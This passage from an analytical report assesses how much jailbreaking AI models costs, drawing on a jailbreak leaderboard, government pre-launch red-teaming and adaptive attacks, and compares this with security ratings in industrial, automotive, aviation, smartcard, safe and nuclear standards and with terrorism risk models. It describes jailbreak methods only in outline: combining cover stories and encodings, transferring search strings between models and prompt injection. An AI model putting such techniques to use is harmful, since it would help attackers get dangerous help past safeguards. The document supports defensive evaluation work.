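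Later training can also undo earlier gains. For Tulu 3, a model whose developers published each stage of its training, the cost of breaking it with templates fell by half between an early stage and the final one, and the attacks' success rate rose from 50% to 90%.

An attacker can even do most of the work where the developer can't see it. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the internal search on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, then tried the resulting strings on a different model with 8 billion parameters. The strings worked on 15% of requests. The attack took little compute, but further searching on the small model hardly improved its success rate.

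These are small models, and ten queries is a small budget. Even the internal search took only 3 to 10 hours on one graphics chip for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request, which is too little to deter an attacker. The totals are also uncertain, because by the paper's own formula and average text lengths, a single verdict from the judge would take about 32 trillion operations, more than several of the totals in the table.

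The method also prices each request separately, but someone who wants help with a long project would do better to look for a universal jailbreak.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what a universal jailbreak costs on leading commercial models. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as cover stories, encodings and follow-up questions. Most came from public sources, and the researchers adapted them because developers tend to block exact copies of well-known attacks. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

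The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more from blocks that he or she expected to work. They tried all 1,500 on each model, using harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. There were 72 requests per domain, too many to try with every combination, so each combination had to qualify in three rounds:

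1. It had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain.
2. It then had to work on at least 12 of another 24.
3. Finally, the researchers tried it on all 72. If it worked on at least three-quarters of them, they counted it as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

The tests ran in the week of 29 June 2026 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in the week of 13 July for the other three models below. The counts include every combination that was universal in at least one domain.

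| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 is enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested, but the technical results do not support this. A jailbreak counted if it was universal in just one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

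The expert's results show how much the search method matters. On Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak, compared with three in four of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was one in 56 random combinations and nearly half of the expert's. Both methods used the same building blocks, and the expert had not tailored the choices to either model. An attacker with the expert's experience would need to try only one to three combinations on average.

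The researchers used another AI model to judge the answers, and checked it against human verdicts on 600 of them. It rarely flagged a harmless answer, but it missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of every biological jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67% and fail the three-quarters test. It probably misses fewer answers from the best jailbreaks, since ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, its errors weaken the evidence from finding no biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. The judge also did not check whether the dangerous answers were correct.

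### The price of a jailbreak that nobody found

When a search succeeds several times, the simplest estimate of cost is the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also made a fuller estimate for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and wants to be sure that it is reliable. It multiplies three things:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works.

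They raise the last number if the successful combinations are nearly identical, because ten copies of one trick are harder to find than ten different tricks. Their attacker tries each combination on 8 requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. He tests each remaining combination on 103 requests in total, enough to be fairly confident that it works three-quarters of the time.

The estimated cost depends heavily on this procedure. A universal jailbreak for chemical requests on Grok 4.5 costs an estimated $102, but would cost $719 if the attacker skipped the quick check and tried every combination on all 103 requests. For Grok's cyber safeguards, the announcement lists $24, while the fuller estimate is $206.

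If the search finds nothing, there is no average to calculate, so Timm and colleagues use the 3/*n* rule. The rule applies because they drew the 1,000 combinations at random from a known pool. If none works, the upper limit on the share of the whole pool that works is about 3 in 1,000. An attacker who draws from the same pool then needs to try at least 333 combinations on average. Multiplying this number by the cost of trying one gives the lower limit on the cost of finding a combination that works.

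The lower limit is therefore a third of the cost of trying 1,000 combinations without success, so a limit of $14,200 implies a total cost of about $43,000. But if $58 is FAR.AI's spending on Grok 4.5 divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found, the whole random search on that model cost only about $3,700, which would give a limit of about $1,200. The published limit is $14,200 for every model and domain where the search found nothing, including Grok's biology safeguards. That limit seems to be based on a much higher cost per combination than FAR.AI paid on Grok.

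The ranking of the models does not depend on the $14,200 figure. Finding 63, 18 and 0 jailbreaks in 1,000 tries is a clear difference, and the order stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied their other assumptions. But FAR.AI's claim that the cost of breaking these models varies more than a hundredfold does depend on that figure.

The $14,200 lower limit is also only an average, so Timm and colleagues overstate their result when they say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least that much if a jailbreak exists. If exactly 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, an attacker who tried 100 of them would have about a one in four chance of finding one that worked, for less than a third of the $14,200. FAR.AI warns that the result is not a "certificate of safety" and that its prices are for an attacker who already has its tools.

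### GPT-5.6 Sol in two tests

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had found some in every round of its pre-launch tests. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which summarises OpenAI's account, these jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing programs to exploit them. They also seemed not to reduce the model's performance on public tests of hacking skill.

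Both tests covered cyber misuse, but they differed in most other ways:

| | FAR.AI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Public version, mid-July 2026 | Versions from before the launch |
| Method | 1,500 combinations fixed in advance | Experts who developed jailbreaks for the model |
| Cyber tasks | Written answers to single requests, some with a fixed follow-up | Long tasks in which the model uses tools |
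| Universal jailbreaks | None found | Found in every round |

The difference in timing alone could explain the results. OpenAI had acted against the reported jailbreaks by the time FAR.AI ran its tests, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger system. The Institute's testers may also have had more help than an outsider would. In earlier work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some protections so they could test others separately. If they had similar access for the cyber tests, an outsider might have needed much longer.

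The same applies to GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it, but the Institute's six-hour cyber jailbreak had worked on an earlier version of the safeguards.

Neither case therefore proves that FAR.AI's method misses jailbreaks that experts would find in the same system. But the Institute expected further red teaming of GPT-5.6 to find similar jailbreaks, which is a good reason not to treat $14,200 as the price for every kind of attacker. The Grok and Gemini results are clearer evidence that the cost of breaking a system applies only to the search method used, because in those tests the expert and the random search attacked the same system with the same building blocks.

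### Attackers that adapt

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers because running them on every model and request would have cost too much, although they can be much more effective against strong safeguards. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard is not meant to be the hardest possible test.

Two results show what this can hide. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose adaptive attacks broke 12 published defences whose originally reported failure rates were near zero. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an automated search that broke safeguards of Anthropic and OpenAI for about $330 and $210 respectively. Those figures exclude months of development, and the accounts used were exempt from bans.

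Those prices are far below $14,200, but they are for earlier safeguards, and both companies have since taken measures against the attack. FAR.AI's estimate also excludes the cost of building its toolkit, which someone could largely assemble from public sources. The Institute's figures exclude months of expert work, which most attackers could not do, and the cost of replacing banned accounts. A criminal group that had to develop such a search itself would pay far more than $330, while one that obtained a finished program would mainly pay for queries and new accounts.

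OpenAI has found a similar gap between performance on standard tests and performance against an attacker trained for the job. Its latest models all do so well on common robustness tests that the scores no longer distinguish between them. But its earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models. GPT-Red used prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page. These attacks threaten the model's user more than they help someone seeking dangerous information, so the result is only weak evidence of what a misuse jailbreak would cost. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which became much more robust to prompt injections.

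## How other industries set requirements against attackers

Many products can fail because of an accident or an attack. A car's brakes, for example, may stop working because a chip burned out or because someone broke into the car's computer network. Several industries have separate rules for accidents and attacks. Most accident rules limit how often a product may fail, while most security rules describe the attacker or the difficulty of the attack.

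| Industry | Limit on accidents | Requirement against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial plants | IEC 61508: dangerous failures per hour or per demand | IEC 62443: four levels, each for a more capable attacker |
| Cars | ISO 26262: for the most critical functions, a target of under one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours | ISO/SAE 21434: a rating of how feasible each attack is |
| Aircraft | About one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, for each failure condition | DO-326A and related rules: severity of the harm combined with difficulty of the attack |
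| US nuclear reactors | A benchmark of one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of running | A described attacking force that the plant must be able to defeat |

Even safety standards for accidents, such as IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, use calculated failure rates mainly for hardware that breaks at random. For software mistakes, they mostly prescribe development and testing methods.

### Industrial plants

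IEC 61508 keeps attacks out of its safety integrity levels. If engineers can reasonably foresee a malicious act, its 2010 edition recommends a separate analysis of security threats and refers them to the IEC 62443 series, which covers industrial control systems. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* summarises the four security levels in that series:

| Level | Attacker | Skills | Motivation | Resources |
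|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who breaks a rule casually or by accident | None | None (mistakes) | One person |
| 2 | Cybercriminal or hacker | General | Low | One person working alone |
| 3 | Hacktivist or terrorist | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate | A group of hackers |
| 4 | Nation state | Specific to industrial control systems | High | Teams from several disciplines |

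Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security* calls these definitions qualitative. A plant owner assesses the risks, chooses a target level, and buys components with suitable levels. The owner may consider how likely an attack is when choosing the target, but the level does not include a probability.

The standard for whole control systems, IEC (2019), groups its requirements under seven headings, such as controlling who can log in and responding to events in time. Higher levels add stricter requirements. At level 1 the system must identify its users, and at level 2 it must identify each user individually. Level 3 adds a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, for anyone connecting from an untrusted network. Level 4 extends this to every network.

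A system therefore reaches level 3 by having certain features, and nobody has to measure how long it would withstand a group of hackers. Littlewood and colleagues made the same objection to official security ratings in 1993.

The descriptions of attackers are also imprecise. Schneider Electric lists hacktivists and terrorists at level 3, while the guide from PLCnext, an industrial automation platform, describes experts who attack for profit. The descriptions also become outdated, because attackers' means, resources, skills and motivation have increased significantly, according to ISASecure, which certifies products under these standards. A group of hackers may now be able to do what only a government could when the owner chose the target level.

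### Cars and aircraft

Under ISO 26262, car engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and whether the driver could still keep control. The three ratings determine how strict the requirements are.

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, keeps a rating for harm but adds one for *attack feasibility*, from very low to high. One of its methods scores an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment it needs, and a higher score means lower feasibility. Engineers then combine feasibility and harm into a single risk value.

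Feasibility takes the place that probability has in an ordinary risk calculation, but it describes only what an attacker would need and leaves out how many people want to try. For example, an attack that lets a thief drive the car away and an equally easy one that only flashes its lights have the same feasibility, although thieves will use the first far more often.

Aviation makes a similar change. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out one acceptable way to meet its rules in *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020), which accepts the process in DO-326A and the methods in its companion DO-356. A manufacturer identifies what needs protection, the paths an attacker could take, and the effect on safety. It then judges whether the severity of each effect, combined with the "potentiality to attack", is acceptable. If not, the manufacturer adds protection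 and repeats the assessment. EASA sets no numerical limit on successful attacks, such as one in a billion flight hours.

The severity scale comes from the safety rules. A possible "major" effect, for instance, may be unacceptable on a large airplane but acceptable on a large helicopter. The required result is absolute, in that the assessment must find either no vulnerabilities or none that anyone can exploit to cause an unacceptable effect. It covers only the vulnerabilities and attacks that somebody has thought of, so it is not necessarily stricter than a target of one in a billion.

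EASA therefore expects the work to continue after the aircraft enters service. Operators report security incidents to the designer, who must also assess threats that the original analysis did not foresee.

Some aviation guidance still uses likelihood, although according to CANSO's *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Guide* (2023), written for air traffic control providers, threat assessment is replacing probability in some industries. EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.AR Issue 1, Amendment 1* (2025) includes a diagram in which safety analysts give security analysts a target "compromise likelihood", and the security analysts report back the likelihood achieved. This lets the two groups discuss risk in the same terms, but someone still has to justify the likelihood, and the methods for random failures cannot do this for an attacker who adapts.

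### Scoring an attack

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security, describe attackers in more detail. An evaluator looks for ways to break the product, then calculates the *attack potential* each one requires by adding up points for the attacker's time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to it.

IPA, the government agency that runs the scheme in Japan, gives two examples of attacks that use a tool from the internet. An expert has to modify the tool in the first example, but it works as it is in the second.

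| What the attack needs | Expert modifies a tool | Experienced person uses a ready-made tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to two weeks: 2 | Less than a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 12 | 3 |

On this scale, an attacker with "Basic" potential can exploit a weakness that totals 9 or less, while one that totals 10 to 13 requires "Enhanced-Basic" potential. Products at the three lowest assurance levels only have to resist Basic attackers, so a product with the first weakness passes at those levels. It fails at the fourth level, where products must also resist Enhanced-Basic attackers. A product with the second weakness fails at all four levels.

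A product can therefore pass with a known vulnerability if it is hard enough to exploit. The certificate does not cover attackers stronger than the level tested. FMV, the Swedish certification body, explains that its evaluators do not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more when they test for resistance to Basic attackers.

The points also give effort a common unit, which Littlewood and colleagues had been unable to find, but the unit is set by convention. On IPA's scale, an attack scores three more points if it needs an expert instead of a proficient attacker, and one more if it takes a few days instead of a few hours. Nobody has shown that the first difference adds three times as much effort as the second. A score of 12 therefore does not mean that an attack is four times as hard as one that scores 3, or a quarter as likely.

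### Finding an attack and repeating it

Smartcard evaluators use a version of the attack potential scale that scores the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it. The current draft of the EU rules, ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), assumes that whoever finds the attack writes instructions that another attacker can follow.

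Suppose an expert spends three weeks learning how to extract a secret from a bank card by disturbing its chip with a laser. The equipment costs €50,000, and the attack works on about one card in 50. With the expert's instructions, a trained person can repeat the attack in less than a day.

| What the attack needs | Finding it | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 |
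| About 50 cards | 2 | 4 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 13 |

The attack's two phases together score 26. On the smartcard scale, 25 to 30 means the card resists attackers with up to Moderate potential, and 31 or more means it resists those with High potential. If the attack worked on every card, it would lose the six points for needing 50 of them and score 20, so the card would resist only attackers with Basic potential.

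This use of probability remains valid against an attacker because the one-in-50 chance describes a particular attack that evaluators have tried, not how often cards will fail in general use. The scale converts that chance into the number of cards the attacker must obtain.

The rules also cover the case where one success makes all later attacks trivial. If every card contains the same master key and the attacker extracts it while working out the method, the repeat phase adds no points. A universal jailbreak has much the same effect as extracting that key.

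Smartcard evaluators sometimes get unlocked cards that make testing faster. Similarly, AI developers have given some red teams access that an outsider would lack. The smartcard rules add as many as nine points for such help, depending on how closely the manufacturer guards the unlocked cards. The evaluator must also estimate what the attack would take without these cards, so that the reported time is not one that only a privileged tester could achieve.

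How long an attack can take and still be useful depends on how the card is used. An attack that takes a week is useless if the bank disables a lost card within days, but one that takes a year may be worthwhile if the card holds a key that works throughout the system.

ENISA suggests spending about three months of one person's work on testing a new chip. The score for the easiest attack evaluators find in that time may overstate, but not understate, how hard the chip is to break, because they may have missed an easier one. For attacks that would take longer, they can extrapolate from measurements, but they can't rely on intuition or a lucky success.

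### A described enemy

Nuclear regulators go further than scoring attacks and specify the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, in a description called the *design basis threat*. The US version includes well-trained attackers with automatic weapons and explosives who are willing to die and may have help from an employee. It also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The exact size of the force is secret so that real attackers cannot plan to bring a larger one.

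Mock attackers test the guards at each US nuclear power plant at least once every three years. Security analysts also calculate the probability that a plant would stop an attack, but they usually assume that an attack takes place rather than estimate how likely one is. If guards have a 90% chance of intercepting the attackers in time and an 80% chance of then defeating them, the plant has a 72% chance of stopping the attack. Because attackers choose their route, analysts look for the route on which the plant is least likely to stop them.

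The 72% figure depends on the described force, and a larger one might do better. US rules don't require plant owners to defend against every larger force. They exempt owners from protecting against attacks by an enemy of the United States, which are the government's responsibility. This exemption makes clear who has to deal with stronger attackers, but it doesn't make the plant safer from them.

Someone also has to decide which attacks the defences must withstand, and the people who pay for those defences have an interest in the decision. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, criticised how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had revised its design basis threat. The commission's staff had removed some weapons from a draft after the industry objected. The auditors thought this made it look as if the threat was based on what the industry considered reasonable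 to defend against, instead of on what terrorists could do.

### Minutes and tools

Burglary ratings for safes specify how long a safe must resist attack and which tools the attackers may use. Under the American system, a safe rated TL-30 must resist 30 minutes of work by expert testers with hand tools, drills, power saws and similar equipment. A safe rated TRTL-30 must also resist a cutting torch for that long. Testers stop the clock when they put down their tools to rest or plan the next step.

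The European standard, EN 1143-1, gives stronger tools more weight. Testers multiply the minutes spent with each tool by a factor for that tool, then add a fixed amount for each tool used. If a powerful cutter counted for ten units a minute plus a fixed 15 units, a six-minute attack with it would score 75. A Grade III safe has to withstand at least 120 units before testers gain full access.

These ratings are useful because buyers can compare the delay with the response time. A shopkeeper whose alarm brings the police in 15 minutes can buy a safe that takes burglars 30 minutes to open, without knowing how often they will come.

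A rating of this kind covers only the tools and techniques used in the test. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson says that a lab in 2000 might have required a lock to withstand picking for ten minutes but not considered bumping, in which an attacker strikes a specially cut key to make the pins jump. By 2010, better tools had made bumping a major threat. A modern angle grinder or burning bar can also open some vaults certified to resist attack for ten minutes in much less time.

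Anderson adds that labs in some countries, including Germany, have withdrawn certificates as attacks improved, while American labs seem reluctant to, perhaps because they fear lawsuits. A rating can therefore remain in place after attackers have become more capable than those it was based on, even if every test was fair.

### Why software is harder to rate than a wall

Walls are rated by how long they resist fire. A wall with a certain wooden frame, insulation and plasterboard lasts one hour, and a different construction lasts two. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, asked why software had no similar security rating. In *On the Brittleness of Software and the Infeasibility of Security Metrics* (2006), he reluctantly concluded that it could not have one without a major change in technology.

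Bellovin starts from the fact that all software has bugs. Some bugs in security software will affect security, so even a carefully checked program may contain a hole that attackers can exploit very quickly once they find it. He knew of no way to measure how much effort a clever attacker would need to find such a hole. One bug can also destroy a program's whole protection, whereas fire usually gets through a wall only at the weak spot.

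Bellovin did not expect extra layers to solve this, because he assumed an attacker could beat them one at a time, as can happen with stacked filters. Layers can also interfere with each other and create new vulnerabilities. An alarm may not help, because an attacker can buy a copy of the system and practise on it at home, and an automated attack may finish before anyone reacts.

Bellovin's argument is strongest against ratings based on how something is built, like the fire rating or the levels of IEC 62443. A builder who uses the same materials can expect the same hour of fire resistance, because fires do not get better at finding a wall's weak points. Safes are more like software, since burglars do learn. But a burglar who knows the best place to cut still has to cut through the steel of every safe, while someone with a working software attack can often copy it with almost no effort.

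The argument is weaker against a rating that describes only the attacks already tried. Smartcard evaluators can truthfully report that the easiest attack they found needs an expert, three weeks and €50,000 of equipment, but they cannot rule out an easier one. The timed attacks on AI safeguards have the same limitation.

Bellovin also mentioned two developments that could change his mind: software that automatically repairs a flaw after an attacker exploits it, and a way of combining layers of defence that makes them much stronger together than their individual strengths would suggest. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers already has some of the benefit of self-repairing software, since it can fix a filter for all users at once. Attackers also can't buy a copy of the model to practise on, although they can practise on other models and hope that the attack transfers.

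### When a certificate gets old

Anderson objected to the Common Criteria on grounds of time and incentives. By 2020 he considered one-off evaluations "moribund", and he thought most people would find it quaint to call a device secure because someone had paid a lab $100,000 to test it five years earlier. Phones and laptops get security updates about once a month, but the Criteria did not cover re-evaluation after changes. If a company fixed known holes in a certified version, the fixed version could therefore lack certification.

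Vendors also choose and pay the labs that evaluate their products. An earlier European scheme had introduced this arrangement, and vendors shopped around for the lab that would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest. Anderson reports that an evaluation in Germany was very strict and cost perhaps three times as much as one in Hungary, where labs were lenient with their customers. Vendors could also write the requirements to cover what they already did well, for example by having the start-up code evaluated and leaving out most of the operating system.

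Even so, Anderson credited the scheme with limited success for specialised products such as smartcards. A committee of officials from European intelligence agencies kept those evaluations honest for a while. He thought the scheme was hard to take seriously outside Europe. The United Kingdom left it in 2019.

The certification schemes partly account for attacks becoming easier over time. IPA tells evaluators to use current information in every evaluation, because faster hardware or a newly published tool can lower the attack potential needed to exploit a weakness. ENISA reviews its list of smartcard attacks as methods improve. Once the certification authorities decide that a type of attack is no longer new, evaluators stop giving points for the time and expertise that went into inventing it. If all the expert's work on the bank card had gone into inventing the method, the attack's score would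 fall from 26 to 18, and a similar card would resist only Basic attackers.

The Common Criteria evaluation manual (2022) also requires evaluators who combine certified components into a larger product to check whether new technology has made an old weakness much easier to exploit. These rules keep new evaluations current, but they don't affect a certificate already issued unless someone reviews it. The EU's version of the scheme partly addresses this by limiting certificates to five years and requiring their holders to watch for new vulnerabilities.

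The scheme has also stayed in use since Anderson's verdict. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria was its first major revision since 2017, and GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry group that develops standards for secure chips and devices, still uses the smartcard scoring method. Continued use doesn't prove that the scores are right, since governments and banks may require certificates whether or not they predict attacks. GlobalPlatform's experts also say that such an assessment is difficult to apply to software, where evaluators have limited time to examine a large amount of complex code and a long list of known vulnerabilities. A smartcard is small enough for a lab to examine closely in three months, but a large language model and the filters around it would be much harder to examine that closely in the same time.

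## Field records and expert estimates of attackers

To work out his yearly risk of burglary, a shopkeeper who knows that his safe withstands 30 minutes of drilling must still estimate how many burglars will try and what tools they will bring. An AI developer who wants to state the yearly risk of misuse needs similar estimates of how many people will seek dangerous help, how long they will keep trying, and how often they will succeed. The developer could get these estimates from records of past misuse or from experts.

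### What a misuse record leaves out

Engineers often judge a machine by its service record. If 1,000 pumps ran for five years and ten of them failed, similar pumps will probably fail about once per 500 pump-years. This works because somebody notices when a pump stops, and because the causes of pump failure don't adapt to repairs.

AI developers have records too. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with two filters. One checks each request, the other checks the request together with the answer, and both log what they block. The developer bans users who keep making suspicious requests, and a person reviews the worst cases.

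Such logs are a good record of failed attacks. But attacks that get past both filters leave no entry, and the developer most needs to count those. Some come to light later because somebody posts the jailbreak online or claims a reward for reporting it, but an attacker who keeps quiet may never appear in any record.

The number of banned accounts is therefore weak evidence of how many users attempt misuse. If a developer bans 100 accounts in a year for seeking help with biological weapons, and its filters catch 90% of such users, about 11 others went undetected. If the filters catch only 10%, 900 went undetected. Bans can also rise while misuse falls. If the number of these users halves from 1,000 to 500 while the developer raises the detection rate from 10% to 50%, bans rise from 100 to 250.

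Reviewers could estimate how much misuse the filters miss by reading a random sample of conversations. If they found 20 cases of misuse, and the filters had flagged 15 of them, the filters would be catching roughly three-quarters of misuse. But if one conversation in 10 million involved serious misuse, reviewers would have to read about 200 million conversations to find 20 cases.

Even a complete list of jailbreaks would not show how much harm they caused. Many people who get a dangerous answer are curious or testing the system. When somebody does use the answer, the harm happens elsewhere, perhaps months later, and investigators may not learn that the person used an AI model.

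### Records from before a repair

Past attacks can also give a false idea of what a repair would achieve. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, illustrate this with invented records of two kinds of attack:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
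| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as well as A for both groups. A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who cannot tell the two groups apart sees only that row, and would spend money on stopping A. If the defender makes A harder and the elite attackers switch to B, they will succeed more often than before.

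An AI developer who ranks jailbreak techniques by their past success has the same problem. A technique may have a high success rate because it is effective, or because skilled people preferred it. When the developer blocks it, they will try something else, and the record does not show how well the new technique will work.

Frequent repairs also prevent any one version of a safeguard from building up a long field record. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example retrains its model and its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. This is good for security, but it means no version is in use for more than a day.

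### The dispute over terrorism risk

When records are this weak, one can ask experts how likely an attack is. The US government did so for bioterrorism, using a formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence:

risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × harm if it succeeds.

An attack with a 10% chance of happening this year, a 50% chance of success and a likely toll of 1,000 deaths would have a risk of 50 expected deaths a year.

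In 2004 a presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security to assess biological threats every two years. The department's 2006 assessment used an event tree to rank 28 biological agents. An event tree is a diagram that splits an attack into steps and gives each possible outcome a probability. Engineers had developed this technique, called probabilistic risk assessment, for accidents in systems such as nuclear reactors. Experts supplied the probabilities, including those of the terrorists' decisions.

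A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment and in 2008 recommended that nobody base decisions on it until the department had corrected its faults. Some were mathematical errors. The committee's more basic objection was that the assessment treated terrorists' choices as random events, like storms. It wanted the probability of each choice to be an output of the analysis, because terrorists watch a country's defences and adjust their plans. The experts had based their probabilities on past events, although terrorists plan for the future. The committee also rejected the department's calculation of repeated attacks, because the first attack would change all the assumptions behind the second.

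The committee still considered probability theory suitable for the task. A chapter of its report, the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, describes three ways to model the terrorists' decisions. One is a Stackelberg game like the airport patrols, except that the attacker sees which defences the defender has bought and the defender can use them to limit damage after the attack. If the attacker wants something other than maximum damage, the defender will do better than the model predicts.

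The committee also recommended red teaming as a fairly cheap way to discover what planners have overlooked about their opponents. But it pointed out that planners cannot work out how to divide money between defences directly from the weaknesses that red teams find.

The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the old approach in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. They accepted that terrorists may adapt and that game theory might help, but considered expected harm a useful first indicator of risk. They argued that every probability depends on what the person stating it currently knows, and that terrorism does not differ fundamentally from natural disasters or machine failures in this respect.

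Brown and Cox disagreed because an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can learn what the defender expects. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they look too difficult. That leaves the third as the only one he might attempt, whichever attack the experts put there. Keeping the ranking secret prevents this, but the attacker may still know things that the experts do not.

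Their main example shows what this can cost. An attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which would cut the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, which would cut them to 200,000. The best choice depends on whether the attacker can find out in advance if B will work:

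| Defence | Expected deaths if he cannot find out | Expected deaths if he can |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Light protection against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

If the attacker can't check beforehand whether B would fail, he chooses B because it is more likely to succeed, so the defender should concentrate on B. If he can check, he switches to A in the 40% of cases where B would fail, so the defender should split protection between the two. Even experts with perfectly accurate figures for A and B would recommend the wrong defence if they ignored what the attacker could learn. People who attack AI models can usually learn a great deal, because they can test a jailbreak on a harmless question before relying on it.

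In earlier papers, Cox criticised the formula for ignoring dependence between its three factors. A stronger defence makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it may also make an attack on that target less likely and an attack on another more likely. Brown and Cox advise defenders who don't know what attackers know to list the attack probabilities consistent with the evidence, then choose the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest.

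Ezell and colleagues are right that an expert can state a probability of attack under present defences, and an insurer might find that number useful. But someone choosing between defences needs a separate estimate for each one that accounts for how attackers would respond to it. Using the same probability for every option assumes that attackers would not respond.

### From evasion time to expected harm

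Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes an *uplift model*, which estimates how much additional harm an AI assistant would cause. It applies to novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

The risk in any situation is

R = *a* × D × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected harm from each success. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to work, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who works for time *t* succeeds. The integral is therefore the average chance of success, taking into account that some people give up sooner than others.

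The success curve *p*(*t*) depends on the help available. Experts estimate one curve for a world without the assistant and another for an assistant without safeguards, using tests of what the model can do. Timed red-team tests measure how long it takes to evade the safeguards. During the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned rather than banning them, because constant bans would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks. The developer then adds the time it would take to get a new account, which a second red team measures separately.

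The model uses these times to slow down the unsafeguarded curve. If a novice makes Q requests a day, *r* requests take him *r*/Q days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(*r*) days, then

*p*(safeguarded) at *r*/Q + E(*r*) days = *p*(unsafeguarded) at *r*/Q days.

Someone who must spend 20 days evading safeguards for every 10 days of useful work makes as much progress in 30 days as they would in 10 without safeguards.

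Uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. In at least one copy of the paper, the second equation calculates the no-assistant risk from the success curve for the *unsafeguarded* assistant. This must be a slip, since the paper defines a no-assistant curve that would then go unused. With the wrong curve, good safeguards would seem to make the world safer than it would be without the assistant.

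### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Novices make 20 attempts a year, of which 16 last 30 days and four last 120 days. Each day of useful work with the safeguarded assistant requires two extra days of evading the safeguards.

| Situation | Success in 30 days | Success in 120 days | Expected successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.056 | |
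| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 0.36 | 0.304 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.092 | 0.036 |
| Universal jailbreak removes the evasion time | 1% | 5% | 0.36 | 0.304 |

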